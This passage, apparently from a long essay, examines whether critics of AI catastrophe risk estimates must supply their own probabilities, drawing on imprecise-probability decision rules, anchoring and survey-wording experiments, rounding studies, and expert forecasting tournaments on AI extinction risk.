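The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that people should choose the option whose worst expected value is highest, a rule known as maximin. Here the worst case for both options is a 10% risk. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of $10 trillion. Buying the measure cuts that to $9.9 trillion and adds the $50 billion cost, for a total of $9.95 trillion, so the official should buy it. For protective measures like this one, maximin amounts to acting on the highest probability in the range, so a critic who persuaded the official to replace "10%"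 with "somewhere between 1% and 10%" would not change the decision.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, under which an option is admissible if at least one member of the committee thinks it the best available. Buying the $50 billion measure and declining it are both admissible, and the official may choose between them on other grounds. But declining the $1 billion measure would not be admissible, because it is worth buying even at a 1% risk and so every member would favour it.

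Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, took a more practical approach called robust decision making. An analyst starts with some candidate plans, simulates each in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, looks for those in which a plan does badly, and revises the plan to cope with them. The aim is a plan that does tolerably well in nearly all the futures, even if it is the best in few. The figures below are invented and give the total loss in billions of dollars.

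| Plan | Danger is slight | Danger is serious, with warning signs | Danger is serious, without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Strict rules now | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| Monitoring, with strict rules on standby | 20 | 600 | 5,000 |
| Monitoring, standby rules and some precautions now | 100 | 550 | 800 |

Monitoring with rules on standby looks excellent unless the danger arrives without warning. Adding some precautions fixes most of that weakness, and the resulting plan is never more than $300 billion worse than the best plan for the future that occurs, while strict rules can be $400 billion worse. An analyst can make this comparison without giving any future a probability.

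Defenders of exact probabilities can reply that the table still depends on judgments about likelihood. Whoever adds a column thinks that future likely enough to plan for, and without the last column, monitoring alone would have looked best. This is true, but the table helps the critic, who can dispute a column or a cost without first settling on a probability of catastrophe.

### Elga's two bets

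Elga argues that no rule for choosing with ranges is satisfactory. He imagines someone who receives two offers in quick succession, both concerning some claim H, such as rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. The person cares only about money, knows in advance that both offers are coming, and learns nothing about H between them, so refusing both would be foolish.

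Anyone with an exact probability p for H avoids that mistake. Bet A is worth 15 − 25p on average, so it is worth taking if p is below 60%. Bet B is worth 25p − 10, so it is worth taking if p is above 40%. Every p meets at least one of those conditions. But if someone's range for H is 10% to 80%, Bet A is worth −$5 at the top of the range and Bet B is worth −$7.50 at the bottom. Levi's rule allows that person to refuse each bet when it is offered, and so to turn down a guaranteed $5.

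Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. The person could bet as if H had a probability of 45%, the middle of the range, but then an exact number would have served as well as the range. Alternatively, refusing Bet A could narrow the person's range to between 60% and 80%, which would lead them to accept Bet B. But refusing a bet is no evidence about H, just as putting on a raincoat is no evidence that it will rain.

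The most successful reply uses maximin. A maximin bettor would refuse either bet if it were offered alone. But a bettor who has already taken Bet A will also take Bet B, because doing so turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. A bettor who has refused Bet A will refuse Bet B too. A bettor who foresees this is choosing between $5 and nothing, and so takes both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted that maximin escapes his argument, but pointed out that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information.

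A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White shows how this can happen. A friend picks a claim about which the bettor knows nothing, writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, and puts whichever is true on the heads side. The bettor can't tell which side is heads. When the coin lands with the claim facing up, it has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. The bettor's probability for the claim ranges from 0% to 100%, so their probability for heads, which was exactly 50% before they looked, now does too. The same happens if the denial lands facing up. Before the bettor looks, a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails has an expected value of $2.50. Afterward, its worst expected value is −$10, so a maximin bettor will refuse it. That bettor should therefore pay up to $2.50 not to look.

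Chandler shows that Levi's rule, unlike maximin, still permits refusing both of Elga's bets, even for people who remember their earlier choice and expect to choose rationally later. Bradley and Steele think this is acceptable, since the rule permits the refusal without recommending it. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, attacks the replies that depend on looking ahead, arguing that people with imprecise probabilities bet unstably and so cannot count on knowing what they will do when the second offer comes. She thinks defenders of ranges may have an answer, but one with drawbacks.

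Even if Elga is right, his conclusion gives little help to people who want a number from a critic. He claims only that a perfectly rational person has some exact probability, and he adds that the same evidence may permit more than one. One perfectly rational critic could therefore put the risk at 1% and another at 30%, and neither figure would give anyone else a reason to adopt it.

### Ranges that are too wide

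The widest probability range, from 0 to 1, is a bad choice even for a critic who wants to claim as little as possible, because no evidence can change it.

Suppose a warning sign is ten times as likely to appear when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't. When it appears, each committee member multiplies their odds by ten. A member who began at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, moves to 10 to 99, which is about 9%. But the members at 0 and 1 don't move, and the others still fill every point between them. The range is still 0 to 1, and would be even after a hundred signs. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

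A slightly narrower range works much better. If it starts at 1–50%, one sign moves it to 9–91%, a second to 50–99%, and a third to 91–99.9%, so it widens at first and then narrows toward the answer.

Inertia did not trouble Walley, because he thought total ignorance was a trivial state from which nobody should expect useful conclusions. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that a range of 0 to 1 is never a legitimate belief. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that the problem does not arise for a large class of imprecise beliefs. However, avoiding inertia means excluding the most extreme probabilities, and the evidence may not determine where to stop. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this dilemma for people who adopted ranges because they wanted their beliefs to reflect only their evidence. If the evidence doesn't settle the endpoints,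 they have to choose both arbitrarily.

The widest range, from 0 to 1, is also useless as a guide to action. Levi's rule then permits either adopting or rejecting any measure that would be worth its cost if the catastrophe were certain. Maximin treats the catastrophe as certain. Someone who insists that nobody can know anything about the risk from AI therefore has no basis for saying that governments are spending too much on reducing it.

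### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests a way to report ignorance separately from risk. He asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Someone might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have one. But the die has at least one star and could have as many as four. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star and 4/6 its Plausibility, terms from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence from the 1960s and 1970s.

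An expert's view of a catastrophe can take the same form, as three numbers that add up to one: C for the evidence that it will happen, N for the evidence that it won't, and I for ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as

p = C/(C + N).

The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], which gives 1/3.

Lohn applies this to a study in which one group of forecasters put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%. The sceptics' view could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. These triplets give those two probabilities, but the Belief is 0.0005 in both. If these were the groups' real views, they would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about how much evidence there is against it. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the forecasters for such triplets. Lohn thinks the two groups' arguments suggest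 that their Beliefs did differ.

The gap also depends on his formula, which ignores I. Another common method splits ignorance equally between the two outcomes, so that p = C + I/2. This puts the sceptics at 25% and the worried group at 50%, only a factor of two apart. Methods for turning such triplets back into probabilities can therefore give very different results.

The triplets are more useful for separating kinds of criticism. Suppose a forecaster's triplet is [0.1, 0.3, 0.6], which Lohn's formula converts to 25%. A critic who undercuts half of the evidence for catastrophe moves 0.05 from C to I, and the result is [0.05, 0.3, 0.65], or 14%. A critic who rebuts the forecast with new evidence that catastrophe won't happen, moving 0.2 from I to N, changes it to [0.1, 0.5, 0.4], or 17%. The two probabilities are close, but the undercutting objection lowers only Belief, while the rebutting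 objection lowers only Plausibility, from 0.7 to 0.5, so only the rebutting objection gives a reason to think catastrophe less possible than before.

Bare probabilities are also hard to combine. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%, because each has some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, the standard rule gives 0.03/(0.03 + 0.68), or about 4%. The two figures alone can't settle which answer is right, because the experts were never asked whether the rest was ignorance or evidence against catastrophe.

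Lohn acknowledges weaknesses in his proposal. There are several rules for combining evidence, they can give different and sometimes paradoxical answers, and none is always best. Experts would still be putting numbers on something nobody can measure, so officials should be as sceptical of a stated Belief as of a stated probability. People also have more practice estimating probabilities than Beliefs. He recommends that officials keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. A critic who cited the brief as grounds for giving no number would be misreading it, because officials would still ask for a probability.

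### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Knight assumed that people could at least list what might happen. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (*Dark Speculation*, 2025) argue that with the most advanced AI they often can't, because many of the possible harms have not occurred to anyone. A regulator worried that a new drug will damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like and only needs to find out how often the drug causes it, but nobody has a comparable list of possible harms for AI.

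Carpenter and colleagues propose expanding the list of imagined catastrophes. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters working independently estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups repeat the process to bring in events that no one had imagined before. Carpenter and colleagues base this on an American terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. One is a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, with the street corner, the weight of explosive and the wind direction all specified.

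That example supports only half of the proposal. The insurers estimate what the attack would cost if it happened, but the request gives them no practice at judging how likely it is. The method is also limited because some possibilities will remain unimagined, however many stories the writers produce. Suppose they come up with twenty catastrophes, no two of which could both happen, and the underwriters give each a 0.1% chance. If the underwriters are right, the total risk is at least 2%. Adding up scenarios can therefore give a critic or a forecaster a lower bound, but not an upper one.

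In 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about the ethics of altruism, drew a more radical conclusion from the same kind of ignorance. He argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone are unaware of so many possible consequences of their actions that their probabilities should be too imprecise to justify preferring one action to another. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, dismisses the argument based on Elga's paper, but the replies to Elga make this refutation weaker than it seems. Critics of AI risk estimates should still be wary of borrowing DiGiovanni's argument, because if it works, it undermines the case against AI regulation as much as the case for it.

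### What people can still ask for

If some beliefs should be imprecise, nobody can insist that a critic name an exact probability. "Somewhere between 0.1% and 10%" may be the most accurate answer the critic has. However, *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a proof that no scoring rule for imprecise probabilities can be strictly proper, that is, make honest reporting the single best strategy. A critic who gives only ranges therefore cannot build up the kind of record that a forecaster can.

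The argument also allows people to ask critics for a bound on the risk. If a measure is worth taking when the risk is above 5%, a critic whose range is 0.1% to 10% cannot oppose it on the grounds that the risk is too small, but one whose range stops at 2% can.

Regulators already have ways to work without exact probabilities. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, suggest that a regulator who cannot measure the likelihood could use an upper or lower bound, or could consider severity first and investigate likelihood only if the harm would be severe enough. They also warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation of probability makes their product look safe. A company might, for example, collect little data and then report that it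 had observed no harm. Critics who give a range can do something similar, quoting its lower end when they oppose a measure and then citing its width when asked to defend that figure.

A critic who cannot give even a bound on the risk can still compare plans. If an official asks which of the available plans would have tolerable results whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, the critic may have a well-founded answer. If the critic answers that none is worth adopting at any level of risk, the objection is no longer about uncertainty, and the critic needs to explain why the plans would not work.

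## Experiments on anchoring, question wording and rounding

Experimenters have tested parts of the third objection, that a critic's number would only anchor people to a different number. They have also measured how much the wording of a question changes the number people give, which matters to anyone who asks a critic for an estimate.

### The wheel of fortune

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. A 55-point difference between obviously irrelevant numbers thus produced a 20-point difference in the median estimates, about 36% as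 large. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

People can also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward by too little.

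Anchoring has held up well in replication. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues published the Many Labs project, which repeated 13 psychology experiments in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. Four of the questions tested anchoring. In one, people estimated the height of Mount Everest after learning that it was either more than 2,000 feet or less than 45,500 feet. Anchoring appeared on all four questions and was stronger than in the original study. It was also much stronger than many of the other effects in the project.

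Anchoring can push an estimate of catastrophe in either direction. Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing marbles from a bag. Most preferred a bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to a single draw with a 50% chance. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the chance of one draw and adjust too little. If so, people guessing the overall chance of a catastrophe will tend to guess too high when it needs many steps and too low when it could happen by many routes. Sceptics of AI risk usually describe a catastrophe that needs many steps, while worried people usually describe one with many possible routes. Multiplying the steps out, as some forecasters do, avoids this mistake.

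Critics who give a range, such as "between 0.1% and 10%", have probably drawn it too narrowly. When experimenters asked people for ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the true value fell outside about 30% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this partly to people starting at their best guess and not moving far enough from it.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 members of the public, all college graduates, as a comparison group for the forecasting tournament reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The respondents gave a median probability of 5% that humanity would be extinct by 2100 and 2% that AI would cause its extinction by then.

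The institute went back to the same group and showed them ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then changed the question, asking them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, down by factors of 750,000 and 600,000 respectively.

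A difference of that size would change almost any decision. The safety measure discussed earlier, which removes 1% of the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe, is worth $20 billion if the probability is 2% and about $33,000 if it is 1 in 30 million.

titotal thinks anchoring best explains the drop, and notes that it could work in both directions. The examples may have pulled people toward tiny probabilities, but a question in percentages may pull them above 1%, because people rarely use percentages for anything rarer. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the two surveys differed in at least three ways. The second used odds instead of percentages, supplied examples, and came after respondents had already answered once. To find out which change mattered, the institute would need to assign people at random to percentages or odds, with or without examples.

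Unlike the wheel of fortune, the examples also gave respondents real information. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, demonstrated this in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He asked the host for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. The answer is around 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, and Karger said nobody yet knew whether such examples help on average.

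Some respondents seem to have used the examples more crudely. When the institute repeated the survey without the rarest ones, several people simply chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger said they might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. Someone who means "very unlikely" may well write 2% on a form that asks for percentages and 1 in 30 million on one that lists lightning deaths.

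There is some reason to think the lower figures are too low. In the tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people with top records on short-run questions) both put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004% by 2100, or 1 in 25,000. Geological and astronomical records make this one of the easier risks to estimate. The public's figure for extinction from all causes was 600 times lower than that. This doesn't support the 2% figure for AI, which could be far too high even if 1 in 30 million is far too low.

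Nobody knows how much the change of format would change the estimates of people who think about these risks for a living. By the time of the interview, the institute had not tried it on specialists or superforecasters. Both groups are more used to probabilities than the public, and many specialists already had settled opinions, so the effect on them is probably smaller. But a much smaller effect could still matter, since even a tenfold drop would take a 3% estimate to 0.3%.

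Even practised speakers can use numbers loosely when the answer is small. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and, when the interviewer asked whether she meant a zero chance of extinction, said about 15%. Most people who call themselves pessimists about an extinction risk would find that number high.

Researchers may find better ways to ask people for low probabilities. Karger described an early experiment on questions with known answers in which some methods gave more accurate low probabilities than others, though it had only a few hundred participants at that stage. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a comment on the institute's plans, suggests asking first for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing the range.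 It also suggests showing people what each of their answers implies about the others, so that they can correct their answers.

People who publish risk figures can reduce misunderstanding by giving each figure in more than one format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against comparing risks in the form "1 in 500" and "1 in 700", because some readers see the larger number and think the second risk is greater. It recommends stating the same probability in several ways, such as 5% and 5 people in every 100.

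### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers are also sensitive to wording, at least when they answer quickly. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them several times about the future of their field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

Researchers were asked two questions about advanced AI. One was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The researchers' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, a gap of 69 years.

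The questions about catastrophe produced a smaller but clearer inconsistency. The median researcher gave a 5% probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

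Grace and colleagues also asked some researchers for the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, and others for its chance of happening within a given number of years. People asked for a year tended to give earlier forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar difference with facts such as the distance between New Delhi and Peking. One group named values that they thought had only a 10% chance of being too high or too low (odds of 9 to 1). A second group, given the median answers and asked for the odds, said 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident, since the events it gave a 10% chance occurred 24% of the time. Most published timeline estimates also give dates for fixed probabilities ("10% by 2028, 50% by 2035"), so their early and late dates are probably too close together.

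A critic's number can differ from a forecaster's because they answered different questions. Before its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute spent about six months writing definitions. Karger said earlier work had used "AI risk" for anything from AI annoying people to AI causing extinction. If a critic who says 1% means extinction and a forecaster who says 10% means any permanent loss of human control, they may not disagree.

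### What rounding costs

In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested whether distinctions as fine as 60% versus 65% make forecasts more accurate. They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers predicted political events in a tournament that an American intelligence agency paid for. They rounded each forecast to a few broad categories, including the seven phrases that American intelligence analysts use, such as "likely" for 55% to 80%, and compared the accuracy of the rounded and original forecasts.

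Rounding forecasts to the precision of verbal phrases consistently made them less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The loss did not come only from forecasts near 0% or 100%, or from questions about the very near future. So the forecasters' original numbers contained information that the phrases could not express.

The reason is clear from the Brier score. If the true chance is p and a forecaster reports q, the expected score is worse by

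(p − q)².

Someone who correctly believes an event has a 57% chance, but rounds to the middle of "likely", reports 67.5%. The expected score rises from 0.245 to 0.256, which is about 4% worse. The loss is small on one question but adds up over thousands.

The study gives good support to the demand for numbers about elections, wars and other events that forecasters can check within a year or so, but much less to the demand for numbers about extinction. Karger said that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%. The lowest of the seven phrases, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 0.05% chance and rounds it to the middle of that category, 3%, multiplies the risk by sixty. This rounding could reverse a decision about the $1 billion measure discussed earlier, whose threshold was 0.1%, but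 it worsens the expected Brier score by less than 0.001.

### How readers take the numbers

Critics who refuse to give a figure often worry that readers will take it as more precise than it is. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022), a study of how speakers of different languages describe probabilities, cites research showing that numbers can give an illusion of precision. It also notes that verbal estimates can be ambiguous. When the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked 23 officers what probabilities they attached to common phrases in intelligence reports, their answers varied widely.

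The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, defines its probability phrases so that readers interpret them more consistently, but its categories are broad. "Unlikely" means anything from 0% to 33%. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants receive the panel's phrases and others receive a number for each, such as 25% for "unlikely". Choosing one number is difficult because it misrepresents readers who take the word to mean something very different. A critic who calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely" in the panel's sense does not contradict someone who puts it at 10%.

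In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, that tested whether admitting uncertainty about a number reduces trust in it. The 5,780 participants saw either a figure alone or a figure with a range or a verbal warning that it was uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was in words. The figures were measured statistics such as unemployment, and readers might react differently to a guess about extinction. Still, the result gives critics some reason to think they can publish a range without readers dismissing it.

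### Does a rival figure help?

The experiments make it likely that a critic's number will influence people who see it, even if the critic calls it a guess. But withholding a number does not protect readers from anchoring, because they have already seen the estimate under criticism. Suppose a reader would have said 1% unprompted and, like Tversky and Kahneman's participants, moves 36% of the way toward any number they see. An estimate of 10% would move them to about 4%, and they would stay there if the critic gave no number.

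A critic can also give reasons without a number. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested something close to this in Germany in 2000. They took a used car to mechanics and dealers, mentioned a high or low price, and asked what the car was worth. The experts' valuations followed the price they had heard. This anchor had a much weaker effect when the researchers also said that a friend thought the price was wrong and asked for arguments against it, without suggesting a better price.

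An earlier experiment suggests that the exact instruction matters. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed people studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. People usually judge such studies more favorably when they agree with the result. Asking participants to be as objective as possible did not reduce this bias, but asking whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite largely removed it.

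These results favour critics who explain what is wrong with an estimate over those who only call it worthless. They do not support the idea that only a rival figure can counter anchoring. However, the car experts could draw on extensive knowledge of used cars when they questioned the price. Few readers know as much about AI catastrophe, and some may need a number to replace the one they have given up.

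None of these experiments shows whether a counter-estimate on AI risk would mislead policymakers. The participants were mostly students, members of the public and people valuing familiar goods, and the experimenters measured estimates and opinions, not policy decisions. Most of the questions had known answers, so the experimenters could tell when an anchor had made someone less accurate. An experiment on extinction risk could show that a critic's 1% changed an official's estimate, but not whether the new estimate was more accurate.

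A direct test would give one group of officials a forecast of 10%, a second group the same forecast with a criticism, and a third the forecast, the criticism and a rival figure, then ask all of them to choose among policies. The numbers might matter less than either side expects. Karger described research finding that American intelligence agencies made little use of accurate crowd forecasts partly because decision-makers wanted explanations and were not ready to act on a number alone.

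### Collecting estimates in private

Groups that need numbers can limit anchoring by asking people for their estimates before they hear anyone else's. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed during the Cold War. Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. They don't have to defend a public position, so they can change their minds more easily and are less influenced by senior colleagues.

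A newer version is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert first makes a private estimate, usually with a lowest, highest and best value. The group then sees all the answers and discusses the differences, mainly to find out whether people understood the question differently or know different things. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically, so the experts never have to agree on a number.

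*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) adapted this protocol for AI. It breaks a risk into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. In a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change each of these for one type of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between.

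The experts' answers still differed a great deal, especially on quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the damage. They differed less on probabilities, which cannot go above 1. The disagreement grew when the experts considered AI systems that could do harder tasks, and some experts were much more confident than others in judging their own uncertainty. Making estimates privately had kept the experts from copying one another at the start, but it could not give them evidence they all lacked.

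The procedure does not remove every anchor. It compares AI-assisted attacks with a baseline figure for attacks without AI, so an error in the baseline can carry through to the result, and experts who see the baseline first may keep their estimates too close to it. The procedure also works best for questions on which people have not yet seen a number. A critic who has spent months arguing against a 10% estimate cannot forget it before making a private estimate.

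Murray and colleagues published specific figures so that experts could find exactly where they disagree, but they do not recommend using the exact numbers to make decisions. A critic could dispute the number of attackers or the damage from each attack without offering a probability of catastrophe.

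## Forecasting tournaments, where everyone must give a number

Everyone who enters a forecasting tournament, critics included, must give a probability for each question, even one they think has no good answer. The organisers score the forecasts once they learn the outcomes. An entrant with no idea can say 50% every time and get a Brier score of 0.25 on each question, which gives the organisers a baseline for judging the others. Tournaments are therefore a good place to find out what demanding a number achieves when nobody can refuse.

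### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran the best-known of these contests in the early 2010s. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team and recruited thousands of volunteers online, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The volunteers were forty years old on average, mostly male and mostly American, and more than half had postgraduate training. Each year Tetlock and Mellers picked the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters and put them into teams for the following year.

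*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters, kept their lead over several years. If they had only been lucky, they would have fallen back to the average a year later. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that ordinary people in the project were as accurate as experts in some fields, and perhaps more accurate. But the questions were mostly about politics and economics, and most had answers within about a year.

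Tetlock and Mellers improved the volunteers' combined forecasts by "extremizing" them, or pushing them away from 50%. The idea is that each person holds only part of the evidence, so if many people independently say 70%, the pooled evidence probably justifies something higher. One simple version squares the odds, so a forecast of 70%, or 7 to 3, becomes 49 to 9, or 84%. The same formula would turn a 3% chance of extinction into 0.1%. Forecasters can check whether this adjustment helps on elections but not on extinction, where the choice of how to combine people's numbers can change the answer by a factor of thirty.

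### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 172 questions about short- and long-run threats to humanity. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 32 AI specialists. They first made forecasts alone and then revised them in teams, and the superforecasters and experts argued with each other only in the later stages. Participants had to write out their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

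The organisers could not score forecasts about 2050 or 2100 by waiting for the outcomes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. The institute used reciprocal scoring instead. Each participant gave their own forecast, then predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and scored better the closer those predictions were to the actual forecasts.

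The reasoning is that if everyone else is trying to find the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to look for the truth too. The method has worked on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, where researchers could compare it with ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it works only if effort brings people closer to the truth, which they doubt for AI extinction. They also worry that the published medians will anchor forecasters in later tournaments. Because the score ignores a participant's own forecast, someone convinced that everybody else had overestimated the risk could say so without losing points, but would gain none for being right.

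Hadshar's summary of the AI results, which Hadshar wrote with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves under 5,000 people: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
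| AI causes extinction or leaves under 5,000 people: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Estimates varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, while the bottom quarter's figures were too close to zero to read off the institute's graph. So at least a quarter of the AI experts were less worried than the typical superforecaster, and you could not reliably infer someone's estimate from their group.

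The gap between the groups is also smaller for later dates. The experts' median for extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. This suggests the groups disagreed partly about when the danger would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', so different timelines cannot explain most of the gap.

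The two groups disagreed less about spending than about the size of the risk. When the institute asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among the major threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put another risk first only when they divided an imaginary $50 billion, starting from a world that spent nothing on any of these threats. In the survey after the tournament, they gave more of that money to nuclear weapons than to AI. A critic who persuaded the experts to lower their estimate from 3% to 0.38% might therefore leave their spending priorities unchanged.

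### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, though both had incentives to share their best arguments. Morris, writing with the institute, says that before the tournament they expected debate to bring people's probabilities together. But participants disagreed about the chance of extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning.

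Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no outcome will embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because people who expect AI to become dangerous only when it is much more powerful would also give ordinary forecasts for the near term.

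The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to be less worried. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, called reciprocal scoring, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, and among experts in the top fifth it was 0.24%. This gives only limited support to the lower figures, because the experts' top fifth contained just five people, and superforecasters outscored experts mainly by being better at predicting one another. Superforecasters are a small community that has discussed forecasting for years, so they may already know each other's views.

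Fatigue probably played a part too. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and by the time the groups met, those who remained had been working for months. A better test would use fewer people, give them more time together and choose them because they disagreed.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a test, which it called an adversarial collaboration, in April and May 2023. It recruited eleven sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had referred the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, both groups read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

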